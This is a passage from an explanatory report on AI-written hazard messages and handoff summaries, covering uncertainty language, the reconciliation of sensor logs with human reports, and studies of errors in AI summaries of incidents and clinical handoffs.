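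| Inference | The facts may mean little separately | She sees a headache and a generator but not carbon monoxide |
| How sure | The size of the response depends on it | She evacuates a street on a guess, or ignores a near-certainty |
| Unknowns | Silence looks like good news | She assumes that someone has checked the rest of the building |
| Actions so far | Other people may already be responding | Two crews go to the same place and none to the other |
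| Decision needed, and by when | She has other messages to deal with | She files the warning as information |
| Whom to ask | The text can't answer questions | She acts on a doubtful point because checking it would take too long |

Observations and inferences need separate fields because the operator may have to discard one and keep the other. If the caller in the carbon monoxide example adds that the generator is at the far end of the garden, poisoning becomes doubtful, but the husband is still hard to rouse. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), similarly requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish their information from their assumptions and judgements, and to explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong.

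A language model will probably fill in the field for unknowns badly more often than any other, because a missing record gives it nothing to summarise. Ordinary software can fill in part of it from a list of the sensors that should be reporting and the time each last reported. The Common Alerting Protocol lets a sender code urgency, severity or certainty as "Unknown", but that doesn't tell the operator which fact is missing. ODNI goes further and asks analysts to identify gaps and the signs that would change their judgement, and an operator who has that information can send someone to look.

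Existing AI tools do better at presenting actions. *CLEAR-Command* (Doula, Bohlender and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that transcribes fire crews' radio traffic and summarises it with GPT-4. One panel shows each transmission's sender, time, transcript and summary, along with any tasks that arise from it. A second panel lists all the tasks with their priority and whether they have been completed. Neither panel has a separate field for how sure the system is or for what nobody has reported.

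The user study had only 13 participants according to the abstract, or 10 according to the methods section. They identified the tasks in a recorded firefighting exchange more accurately with the system than with the radio alone. But the system displayed a task list that they could largely copy, and GPT-4 both produced that list and marked their answers. The result shows that such a display is convenient, but it provides little evidence about whether a commander would make better decisions with it.

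The decision field again raises the danger of automation bias. SBAR includes a recommendation, which is sensible when a nurse who has seen the patient is speaking to a doctor who hasn't. A more cautious approach for software is to state the choice ("whether to clear the campsite") without recommending an answer. Software should probably recommend one only where the service has agreed on a rule in advance, such as evacuating whenever the water reaches a certain mark.

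### Saying how sure the system is

A sender can express a probability as a number, a range or a word. "70%" is the easiest to use in a calculation like the alert threshold, but it suggests more precision than most forecasts have. "60–75%" shows how rough the estimate is. A word such as "likely" is quick to read, but it is safe only if sender and reader attach the same meaning to it. ODNI therefore defines seven terms:

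| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These definitions differ between organisations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* collects scales in which "likely" means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An American analyst would call an event with a 57% probability "likely", but none of those three organisations would.

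Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well readers understand the ODNI terms. They showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Participants were randomly assigned to see the probability word alone, the word with a link to the table of definitions, the word with a pop-up definition, or the word followed by its range in brackets. The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one.

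In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought this scoring too harsh. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60% because her range, though entirely inside the official 55–80%, was narrower. They rescored the data so that she would get 100%.

| Presentation | Average overlap, original scoring | Average overlap, rescored |
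| --- | --- | --- |
| Word alone | 32% | 51% |
| Link to definitions | 39% | 60% |
| Pop-up definition | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The scores differ a lot between the two analyses, but the ranking hardly changes, and definitions in brackets come first by a wide margin. Just under half of the readers given a link opened it. Operators in a hurry would presumably open it even less often, so a definition in a manual or behind a link is little better than none. The participants were reading single sentences at leisure, and neither analysis measured whether they would have made better decisions. Even so, definitions in brackets take up so little space that there seems little reason to leave them out.

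Readers did worst with "unlikely". For hazards, the word has a second drawback, because it directs attention to the event not happening. Under ODNI's definition, an analyst could correctly call a 40% chance of a dam failure "unlikely", but few people would ignore a warning of "a 40% chance that the dam fails".

In a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers published by the CIA, respondents largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but reached no satisfactory agreement on "possible". Language models also interpret "possible" inconsistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared several models' interpretations of probability words with results from 20 studies of people. The models mostly ranked the words in the same order as people do, but "possible" varied more than any other expression. A few models converted between words and numbers no more consistently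 than chance would predict. Unfortunately, the Common Alerting Protocol uses "Possible" as one of its five certainty codes, though it does define the term.

A probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is. A forecast of 70% might rest on a dozen working gauges or on one. ODNI calls the probability "likelihood" and the strength of the evidence "confidence", and forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence. The reason is that a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that flooding is unlikely" may remember "high" and "flooding". Analysts must also explain the basis for their uncertainty. According to National Intelligence University, the October 2002 American estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it.

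Some researchers train language models to choose hedging words that match their confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its scale on studies of how people interpret 35 such expressions. The evaluation estimates a model's confidence in a statement by comparing it with other answers from the same model. This is a reasonable way to detect guesses, which tend to vary. But if a broken sensor has supplied a false reading, the model may repeat it in every answer and be rated very confident.

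For hazard messages, it seems safer to take the probability from a forecasting model or detector whose calibration someone has checked, and to have ordinary code look up the matching word and print the range beside it. If no such probability exists, the message should say so and describe the evidence instead of letting the language model make up a number.

### A rising river and a failed gauge

In an invented case, at 02:27 an AI system has to brief a county's duty officer, who has just woken up, about a river beside a campsite. The log has six lines.

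| Time | Source | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:40 | Town gauge | 2.40 m |
| 02:10 | Town gauge | 2.40 m (fault flag: last reading repeated) |
| 02:10 | Upstream gauge | 3.10 m, up 0.60 m in an hour |
| 02:20 | Flood model, run without the town gauge | 60–75% chance of water over the campsite bank, at 04:30 at the earliest |
| 02:22 | Caller at the campsite | Water "nearly up to the footbridge" |
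| 02:25 | Control room | Warden on her way to read the depth board at the campsite, due 02:50 |

The system can also read the county's flood plan, which says that the campsite holds 40 people and takes 75 minutes to clear. A poor message might read:

> We are monitoring river levels at two sites. The town gauge is steady at 2.40 m, while the upstream gauge has risen to 3.10 m. Flooding at the campsite is possible later this morning. A caller has reported high water and staff are responding.

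The message is fluent, and almost every phrase has some basis in the log. But the town gauge it describes as steady has stopped working and is repeating an old number, so the most comforting statement in the message is false. "Possible" could mean almost anything, and even under the Common Alerting Protocol the right code would be "Likely". "Staff are responding" sounds as though someone is moving the campers, when the only response is one person going to read a depth board. An officer who reads this message could reasonably decide to wait until six o'clock to look again.

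A better message starts with a headline:

> Decide by 03:00 whether to clear the riverside campsite (40 people). Flooding is likely (60–75%) and would start at 04:30 at the earliest. Ignore the town gauge, which has failed.

The seven fields follow.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Observations | Upstream gauge at 3.10 m at 02:10, up 0.60 m in an hour. Caller at the campsite, 02:22: water "nearly up to the footbridge". |
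| Inference | The river will probably come over the campsite bank, at 04:30 at the earliest (flood model, 02:20). |
| How sure | 60–75%. The model ran without the town gauge, so its basis is weaker than usual. |
| Unknowns | The current level at the town gauge, which has sent no new reading since 01:40, and the depth at the campsite. |
| Actions so far | A warden is due at the campsite at 02:50 to read the depth board. The log has no record of anyone warning the campers. |
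| Decision | Whether to clear the campsite, which takes 75 minutes. Starting after 03:15 risks having people there when the water arrives. If there is no depth reading by 03:00, decide without it. |
| Whom to ask | The warden, by radio, about the depth. The duty forecaster about the model. |

Counting back 75 minutes from 04:30, and another 15 to allow for delays, gives the 03:00 deadline. Since the warden should report the depth reading at 02:50, the officer can wait for it before deciding and wake the campsite manager in the meantime. She could not have known from the poor message that she had this option, or that it would expire.

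The better message still depends on a well-built log. If the flood model had not recorded that it ran without the town gauge, the AI system could not have told the officer, and she would have had no reason to ask whether a dead sensor was the reason for the 60–75% range.

### Short or complete, fixed or free

The full river message, including its headline, runs to well over 150 words and would take most people more than half a minute to read. An officer with half an hour to decide easily has time to read it all, but a call-taker with someone on the line does not, so the headline may have to be her whole message. The river headline just fits the target of about 160 characters that OASIS suggests, since some devices show only the headline. OASIS also advises making headlines as direct and actionable as possible.

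Putting a short headline above the complete message avoids most of the conflict between brevity and completeness, but only if the operator can safely act on the headline alone. Caveats tend to disappear when people shorten a text, so a good test for keeping a detail in the headline is whether it would change what the operator does. The broken gauge belongs there because the officer may well have the town reading on her own screen, and if it appears to contradict the warning, she may believe the reading. The caller's remark about the footbridge can wait for the second part because it only supports what the headline already states.

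One reason to use fixed fields is that software can sort warnings by deadline or put them on a map only if the time and place are always in the same form. The Common Alerting Protocol requires an event type but lets senders word it as they please. As a result, according to the announcement of OASIS's *Event Terms List v1.0*, recipients struggle to compare warnings from different sources. The list offers senders standard terms.

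Free text is better for anything the designers of a code list did not foresee. For the carbon monoxide call, a sender limited to codes would have to choose "Health" or "Other". A sentence can also explain how facts relate to one another. So the time, place, urgency and event type belong in fixed codes, while the inference and the unknowns need sentences under fixed headings.

Compulsory fields create their own risk when a language model fills them in. A busy nurse with nothing to enter under "whom to ask" will leave it blank, but a model told to complete every field may invent a plausible name and extension number. The officer will then discover the error only when nobody answers the call. Every field must therefore allow the entry "none recorded", and the software should check names and numbers against the duty roster before sending the message.

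## Combining sensor records and human reports into one account

The AI system had to combine gauge readings, a forecast and a phone call to brief the duty officer about the river. Evidence about a hazard is often spread across different sources like this. Telemetry gives exact times and values, but only for events that someone has arranged to log. A door log may show that a technician entered a pump room at 03:12, but not why she went in or what she smelled there. She could explain both, but by the end of a night shift she may forget the time, confuse two pumps or leave out something she assumes everyone knows.

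Pasting sensor records and human reports into a language model and asking for a summary is easy, but when the sources disagree, the model may pick one without mentioning the other, and the reader can't tell which statements came from a sensor and which from someone's memory. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, tested a more elaborate method in which software turns each source into a list of facts and compares the lists before a language model writes the report.

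### From two accounts to one

Suppose the duty officer has decided to clear the campsite and is handing the job to a colleague at 04:10. The log has four new lines.

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 03:30 | School (rest centre) requests blankets |
| 03:50 | Minibus 2 arrives at school |
| 03:55 | School receives blankets |
| 04:00 | Footbridge gate locks |

The officer has also typed a note:

> The minibus is still at the campsite. The school needs blankets. There's a man in a tent by the north fence who can't walk. Vehicles should go up the farm track, because the main entrance floods first.

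The first step is to extract typed facts, which are short statements in a few fixed forms, such as who is where and who needs what. Log entries follow a template, so ordinary code can convert them. A language model rewrites the relevant parts of the note as standard sentences, which code then converts. A fact may refer to "someone" if the source gives no name.

Next, the software matches entities, meaning the people, places and things that the facts are about. It uses a list of aliases to identify "the minibus" as Minibus 2. It sends vague descriptions to a language model, which looks for a match in the log. The model finds no match for the man by the north fence, so he stays in the list as an unnamed person.

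The software can then compare the facts and mark where each one came from.

| Fact | Log | Officer's note | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School needs blankets | Yes, 03:30 | Yes | Corroborated |
| School has blankets | Yes, 03:55 | No mention | Log only |
| Location of Minibus 2 | School, 03:50 | Campsite | Conflicting |
| Footbridge gate locked | Yes, 04:00 | No mention | Log only |
| Man by the north fence can't walk | No mention | Yes | Note only |

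These marks are the provenance of the report. Where the sources conflict, the software keeps both versions and flags the disagreement.

The fourth step removes facts that later events have superseded. The school received its blankets at 03:55, so code deletes the earlier need for them. Both sources had reported that need, which shows that a fact can be out of date even when sources agree on it. Someone has to write the removal rules for each kind of work, because software can't determine from the word "received" alone which need to delete.

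Finally, code groups the remaining facts by place and a language model turns them into a report. If it printed the provenance, the result might read:

> A man who can't walk is in a tent by the campsite's north fence (officer's note only). Minibus 2 has been at the school since 03:50 according to the log, but is still at the campsite according to the officer. The footbridge gate was locked at 04:00 (log only).

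Bishop and colleagues' software stores the marks and gives them to the language model, but its reports don't print them as source labels. The advice about the farm track is missing because none of the fact types can hold it.

### Scoring a report by the search it saves

The researchers tested the method on a computer game with a map loosely based on a hospital floor. Thirteen university students each spent ten minutes fetching items and carrying messages for five patients, with a two-minute memory puzzle in the middle to distract them. Each student then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The game logged movements, the start of each conversation and the transfer of items between people, but not what anyone said. So a patient's spoken request could reach the final report directly only if the student remembered it and wrote it down.

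No successor ever played on from these reports. Bishop and colleagues instead compared each one with the true state of the game and estimated how much searching it would save. For each patient, a report could earn credit for three things: where the patient was, what the patient needed, and where to find it. The need was worth a flat 30 units. The value of a location depended on how many rooms a player would otherwise have to search, and a vague location earned partial credit:

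credit = 1 − (rooms still to search / rooms to search without the report).

If there are five patient rooms and the report narrows the search to two, it earns 1 − 2/5, or 60% of the location's value. The total across all patients is the cost saved. False statements count separately. Each one adds the search cost normally attached to that kind of fact, and the total is the misinformation cost. The two scores then go into one formula:

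combined cost = (maximum cost − cost saved) + 3 × misinformation cost.

The factor of 3 reflects the idea that false information is worse than none, because a person goes to the wrong place first and still has to search afterwards. The researchers chose the factor by hand, and it can change which report scores higher. In a hypothetical case with a maximum cost of 100, a report from the log alone saves 60 units and contains no false statements, while a report from both sources saves 80 but has a misinformation cost of 10.

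| Report | Combined cost, factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both sources | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The report from both sources is better at a factor of 1 and worse at a factor of 3. Bishop and colleagues therefore reported the combined measure only descriptively and ran their statistical tests on its two components. That is sensible for a research paper, but a service choosing between the two reports still has to decide how bad a false statement is compared with a missing one.

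### What the human report added

The main comparison used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for all the machine-written reports. The single prompt included the same log and student report that were given to the pipeline.

| Report | Median misinformation cost | Median combined cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's own report | 135.67 | 1,151 |
| Single prompt, both sources | 180.0 | 773 |
| Pipeline, both sources | 45.67 | 370 |
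| Pipeline, telemetry alone | 0 | 275 |

The pipeline clearly beat the single prompt, with a misinformation cost only a quarter as high. Their reports did not differ significantly in cost saved, although 13 game states are too few to show that they were equal. The researchers inspected the false statements and found that the single prompt had repeated the students' mistakes and invented facts that were in neither source.

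It is harder to judge whether adding the students' reports to the telemetry helped. The reports significantly increased the cost saved, because the telemetry log contained none of the dialogue. But students misremembered names, places and tasks, and the pipeline could catch these errors only where the log contradicted them. Most of the pipeline's misinformation came from the students, and telemetry alone had a better combined score.

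That ranking depends on the factor. Subtracting 3 × 45.67 from the pipeline's 370 leaves about 233 units of searching that its report did not save, compared with 275 for telemetry alone. The human report saved roughly 42 more units but added about 46 units of misinformation, so the pipeline and telemetry alone would tie at a factor of about 0.9. These figures are rough because medians don't add up exactly. The same subtraction for the single prompt also leaves about 233, which suggests that the pipeline's advantage over it was entirely in accuracy and would hold at any positive factor.

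A single factor is too crude for real hazards. If the officer is wrong about the man by the north fence, a crew wastes ten minutes looking in an empty tent. If the man is there and the report omits him, he may drown. Here an omission is far worse than a false statement, so the factor should be well below 1. But if the officer had written "everyone is out of the north field" and was wrong, the false statement could lead to the man's death. A system could reasonably pass on an unconfirmed report of a danger but require a second source before telling an operator that a danger has gone.

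Bishop and colleagues also compared two ways of reporting the same facts. One prompt asked for everything, and the other asked only for unfinished tasks and the locations they required. The selective reports saved about as much searching as the exhaustive ones, but they saved more per token (a word or piece of a word), at 2.64 units compared with 1.56. This supports leaving out completed actions that no longer affect what the operator does. In a real emergency, some completed actions still matter, since a successor may need to know that someone has already warned the campers.

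### Does a stronger model make the pipeline unnecessary?

The researchers repeated two of the tests with GPT-5.6-terra, a much stronger model. The median combined cost was 233 with the pipeline and 203 with the single prompt, and the median report contained no misinformation in either case. The stronger model could apparently compare the two sources and draw the right inferences without being given the steps. In the paper's discussion, the researchers still describe the question of whether a frontier model would match the pipeline's accuracy as untested, perhaps because they wrote that part before they ran the comparison.

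Both figures are also better than the small model's 275 with telemetry alone. This suggests that a strong model can use a person's report without passing on as many of its errors, but the researchers didn't run the strong model on telemetry alone, which would have been the fair comparison.

The evidence that the pipeline improves accuracy is therefore much weaker than the first results suggested. The pipeline may still help an organisation that has to use a small model. The small model with the pipeline came very close to the stronger model with a single prompt on cost saved, with an estimated difference of 7.5 units, but the comparison of their misinformation was inconclusive.

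The better remaining argument for the pipeline is that people can audit it. If the colleague finds no minibus at the school, an investigator can look up both claims about its location, see where each came from and check whether the software flagged the conflict. The steps that use ordinary code also always give the same result for the same facts. With a single prompt, the investigator has the inputs and the finished text but no record of how the model chose between the two claims. An explanation the model writes afterwards may not describe what it did.

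This matters a great deal after an accident. It helps the operator at 04:10 less if the report doesn't show her the marks, and nobody has tested whether seeing them would help the readers of these reports. A simpler option is a single prompt that requires the model to cite a log line or a sentence of the note for every statement, but Bishop and colleagues didn't compare their pipeline with it.

Errors can enter the audit trail at both ends, because a language model reads the note and another call to the model writes the report. If the model misreads "the minibus was at the campsite" as "the minibus is at the campsite", the code will record a conflict that never existed. The report may also fail to match the list of facts, even if the list is correct.

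Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, describe a way to check the finished text. Asking a model to review its own draft alongside the source can fail because false claims in the draft influence how the model reads the source. Their system, TIGER, extracts one list of facts from the source and another from the draft, without letting the model see both at once. It then gives each claim in the draft a risk score:

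risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict.

Support measures how closely a claim matches its nearest fact in the source. Conflict is high when a claim and a fact have the same subject but their conclusions differ, and λ sets how much conflict counts toward the risk. Suppose λ is 1 and a draft wrongly states that the footbridge gate is open. The claim might get 0.7 for support, because most of it matches the log, and 0.9 for conflict, giving a risk of 1.2. An invented claim that two boats are on their way might get 0.3 for support and 0 for conflict, giving a risk of 0.7. TIGER would have the model repair the gate claim first, and it leaves low-risk claims alone.

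The scores rely on software that measures similarity of meaning, which often rates opposites like "open" and "locked" as fairly similar because people use them in similar sentences. Zhao and colleagues tested TIGER mostly on descriptions of images, sounds and videos, but they also report better-grounded output in a case study of crisis reports from five disasters. In the campsite report, this kind of check could catch a claim that the final writing step added, but not a mistake in the officer's memory.

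### When the sensor is wrong

Every log entry in the game was true, but real sensors can fail. On the night of the flood, a system that always ranked telemetry above human reports would have used the failed town gauge's reading over the report of a caller who could see the water. Real telemetry needs quality marks, such as the gauge's fault flag and the time of its last new reading. Without them, the software may treat a broken sensor's reading as proof that a person is mistaken.

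Instrument-based estimates can also be accurate for an area but wrong for a particular building. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system that compares social media posts about earthquakes with estimates from PAGER, a US Geological Survey service that quickly assesses shaking, deaths and economic losses. A language model rates each post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and gives a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. The system averages three such ratings and sorts the posts into four groups, so that analysts can treat a plausible post with a confident rating differently from one that seems implausible.

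The researchers give a good example of why the implausible posts shouldn't be discarded outright. When a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, a high-rise building collapsed in distant Bangkok, although the rest of the city had little structural damage. A system relying on regional estimates might have rated a true report of the collapse as implausible. When a report and an estimate conflict like this, the operator should have someone look at the building.

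The ratings call for caution. A large share of the confidence scores were at or near 100, and the researchers note that language models tend to be overconfident. They tested the system on six earthquakes, but measured only whether it separated the posts and changed the resulting reports, not whether the posts it rated plausible were more often true.

### The advice that a list of facts leaves out

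In Bishop and colleagues' game, an average of 56% of the clauses in students' reports described the current state of the task, and 35% gave advice or general lessons, such as working on one patient at a time. Advice made up anywhere from 0% to 66% of a report. A language model sorted the clauses, and people checked its work on 30% of the reports. Their agreement with the model was only moderate overall, but higher for the two main categories.

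The pipeline largely discards this advice and the scoring gives no credit for it, so the students' own reports were probably more useful than their very poor combined cost of 1,151 suggests. But everyone was new to the game and had instructions to write for another beginner. Experienced nurses or control-room staff might spend fewer words on general tips, though they would still have warnings that no sensor could supply.

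At the campsite, the sentence about the farm track could matter more than anything in the log. Listing it as a fact would probably distort it, because it doesn't state where a person or vehicle is. Bishop and colleagues suggest a report in two parts, with the checked state of the task first and the person's own advice in a separate section, marked as unverified. This seems clearly better than having a language model blend the two, because the colleague could read the officer's own words and ask him what he meant while he was still in the building.

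### A reporting system for humanitarian crises

Aid organisations have the same problem on a larger scale. Their evidence is spread across hundreds of documents, and few of the writers are available to answer questions. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that reads a week's documents about one crisis and writes a situation report, a regular account of what has happened, what people need and what aid has arrived. The documents came from a collection covering 142 online sources. About 40% of the collection was from ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, and the rest included other specialist sites and news outlets.

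The software splits the documents into four-sentence paragraphs and groups them by subject. GPT-4o writes questions about each group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removes any that are about the wrong country, too political, too long-term or too vague. For each remaining question, the system searches for relevant paragraphs, and Gemini writes an answer that cites them. GPT-4o condenses the answers into summaries by topic, and the system adds an executive summary at the top. A reader can follow a citation to the original paragraph and document.

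Because models sometimes cite the wrong document, a later step compares each claim with the paragraphs the search returned and can replace the citation with a better match. Shared words make up 80% of the match score, and the paragraph's fit with the original question makes up the other 20%. This could correct a misplaced citation, but it is a weak test of whether a claim is true. "The mountain road is open to trucks" and "The mountain road is not open to trucks" share seven of their eight distinct words, so one could easily be cited as support for the other.

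Decostanzi and colleagues ran the system on 1,117 documents covering 13 crises. Human annotators checked 130 answers, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations, and found 86.3% of the answers relevant. The cited paragraphs fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%. That leaves 17.7% unsupported, although the paper gives the figure as 13.4% elsewhere. The researchers classed 3.0% of the citations as hallucinations, meaning the statement had no basis in any source. These results are not bad for a draft that cost less than two dollars, but they are not good enough for an official to use a casualty figure without opening the source.

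Five humanitarian experts also compared the reports with those of two other systems, without knowing which system had written which. They rated this one well for depth and for combining information. The paper gives final rankings from four of them, and three put this system first. None of the three systems did particularly well on reliability. Four of the experts worked for UNICEF and one for Data Friendly Space, which supplied the documents, and the same experts had advised on the design, so their preference is useful feedback but not an independent test.

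The system also lacks a step like Bishop and colleagues' conflict marking. If one agency reports 40 deaths and another reports 65, an answer can cite either figure accurately and leave the reader unaware of the disagreement. Such differences are common in disasters because agencies count at different times and in different areas. Combining the two designs would keep the links to the original paragraphs and add a comparison of figures by date, place and source.

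Starting from published reports gives this system an advantage over one that reads only social media. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had language models write situation reports from English-language tweets about five disasters and compared them with professional reports. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones. But across the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained exact matches for only 5% to 11% of the official figures from the same day. They also stated their date and issuing organisation less often than the professional reports did.

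Kumar checked by hand 50 official figures that software had failed to find in the tweets, and 45 of them were not there, so a better language model would not have fixed most of these failures. The tweets came from a labelled sample, so some of the figures may have been elsewhere on the platform, where the model couldn't get them. Kumar suggests connecting such systems to the sources of official figures and using social media to find places and needs that someone should check, but he didn't test this.

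## What AI-written incident summaries leave out or get wrong

Language models make mistakes even when a single file contains everything they need. The most detailed evidence about incidents comes from *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), in which security analysts at Google compared AI summaries with ones their colleagues had written. When these analysts investigate a break-in or a leaked password, they record each step in a ticket, a running file on the case. At the end, they condense the ticket into a few sentences for managers, auditors and lawyers. This can be hard because analysts write down theories as they go, and later entries may contradict earlier ones.

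### Six kinds of error

The table gives a real example of each common error. The example of a lost caveat comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), and the others come from the Google study.

| Error | Source records | AI summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | No evidence that anyone had used an exposed key | No mention of this |
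| Invention | Nothing about the project owner's plans | The owner "is working to improve security measures" |
| Wrong severity | The first stage of some malware ran before software blocked the second | Implied that none of it ran |
| Wrong status | The investigation was over | The investigation was continuing |
| Wrong attribution | A security analyst recommended new credentials to a support engineer | The support engineer "immediately advised the user" to change them |
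| Lost caveat | Two doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar in young patients over 26 weeks | The drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young patients |

Misinformation includes invented facts and errors in severity, status or attribution. Omitting a caveat can also misinform, because the sentence that remains overstates the evidence.

An error in a summary often leads the reader to make another. A leaked key is far less serious if nobody used it, so a reader who doesn't know it went unused will probably overrate the incident. The misattributed advice is also worse than it looks, because a manager reading that summary would assume the user had been warned, when the ticket showed only that one staff member had made a recommendation to another.

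AI summaries can also get a case's status wrong in subtle ways. One stated that analysts had closed a case because no action was needed, when they had closed it because they lacked the data to go further. A reader would conclude there was no danger, although nobody knew whether there was.

### Google's test on 50 incidents

Kramer and colleagues chose 50 closed cases from 2022 and 2023, ten of each of five types. They gave the tickets, without the final summaries, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and fairly small Google model, to summarize. The study involved 18 analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. Fifteen of the analysts read up to 15 tickets each and chose between two summaries labelled A and B, one from the model and one that a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons, or 61%.

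| Type of incident | Preferred the human summary | Cited missing details in the AI summary | Cited factual errors in the AI summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

The prompt probably caused some of the omissions. Its instructions were to write two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow and to avoid technical words, code and dates. Analysts then complained that technical details were missing, most often in malware cases, where those details help show how serious the infection is. The AI summaries were longer than the human ones, with a median of 349 characters against 264, so length wasn't the problem. The prompt also included instructions to stick to facts and make no assumptions,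 but the summaries still contained invented information.

Analysts also credited the AI summary with fuller detail in 87 comparisons (41%), often because the human one had left something out. So it isn't clear that the human summaries were more complete overall. But the human summaries were much more accurate, with factual errors in only 9 comparisons, while the AI summaries had errors in 89.

These figures come from the analysts' explanations of their choices, and an analyst who had found one good reason to reject a summary might not have listed the rest. In a second experiment, the researchers asked directly about errors, and analysts reported making at least minor factual corrections to 44 of 75 AI drafts (59%) and adding at least a little detail to 54 (72%). The analysts could also be wrong, as when one complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a colleague had written.

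Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so a current model may not make factual errors at this rate. Published tests on real records lag well behind model releases. For example, two hospital studies published in 2026 used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also date from 2024.

### Why software and doctors gave different verdicts

Software can score thousands of summaries faster and at lower cost than expert reviewers can, but an early hospital study shows the risk of relying on it. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,600 patients whom a New York hospital admitted through its emergency department. They trained Llama 2, a small model by the standards of the time, on 1,500 records and kept 100 for testing. Ordinary code filled in test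 results, vital signs and medications, and the model wrote the rest of the handoff note. Three emergency physicians then rated the AI note and the original physician's note for each of 50 patients.

| Measure | AI notes | Physicians' notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs shared with a reference note) | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| SCALE (support in the source records) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
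| Correctness, out of 5 | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety, out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The AI notes did better on every automated measure, but the physicians rated them somewhat less useful and less safe. Part of the explanation lies in how ROUGE-2 works. In its simplest form, it is

score = word pairs shared with the reference / word pairs in the reference.

Suppose the reference reads "Patient is allergic to penicillin and has a fever", which contains eight pairs of neighbouring words. A draft that reads "Patient is not allergic to penicillin and has a fever" contains seven of those pairs and scores 88%, though the error could kill the patient. A doctor's "Febrile, PCN allergy" is correct and her colleagues would understand it, but it scores zero because it contains none of the pairs.

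The choice of reference notes also helped the model. Hartman and colleagues thought the hospital's handoff notes varied in quality, so they spent about 200 hours improving them. The model learned from some of the edited notes, and the software compared its output with others. The model's output naturally resembled the edited notes more closely than the unedited originals did.

SCALE avoids this problem by checking statements against the patient's records. But Hartman and colleagues point out that automated measures such as SCALE penalise doctors for using shorthand and for adding things they know that aren't in the records. These measures also don't account for how much harm an error could do, which the physicians had to judge.

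The physicians mostly worried about omissions and faulty reasoning. In 13 of their 150 ratings of the AI notes, they judged that missing information could create a significant safety risk, and in 11 that faulty logic could. They rated neither problem that serious in any of the human notes. They saw only minor hallucinations and nothing life-threatening. The three raters were co-authors who had helped edit the training notes, so any bias would more likely have favoured the AI.

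Expert ratings also depend on what the experts know about the patient. Genes and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff*, surveyed emergency staff during their shifts about I-PASS summaries that GPT-4 had written for 50 cases. The median ratings for quality and usefulness were 4 out of 5, and staff raised safety concerns in 6% of cases. Staff mentioned omissions, such as medications or laboratory results, in six comments, and disputed the AI's description of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests in eight. Staff who have just seen a patient are well placed to notice such problems. But the study didn't compare the summaries with human-written ones or survey the ward doctors who would receive the handoff.

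A newer study had almost the opposite result to Hartman's. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested the single sentence an emergency doctor uses to introduce a patient. For 99 patients, emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentence with the original doctor's, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI sentences higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred the AI sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties, a margin that could be due to chance.

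The reviewers could check the sentences only against notes from the patient's previous hospital stay, the same notes the model had used. The doctor had also examined the patient and listened to her, so the doctor could include a new symptom she mentioned, and a reviewer might mark it as unsupported. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a likely upper limit on the AI's advantage.

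They also found that, in early attempts, GPT-4o presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. An old normal result could falsely reassure a doctor about a patient who has since become ill. Adding three examples from similar cases to the prompt greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

### Causes and caveats

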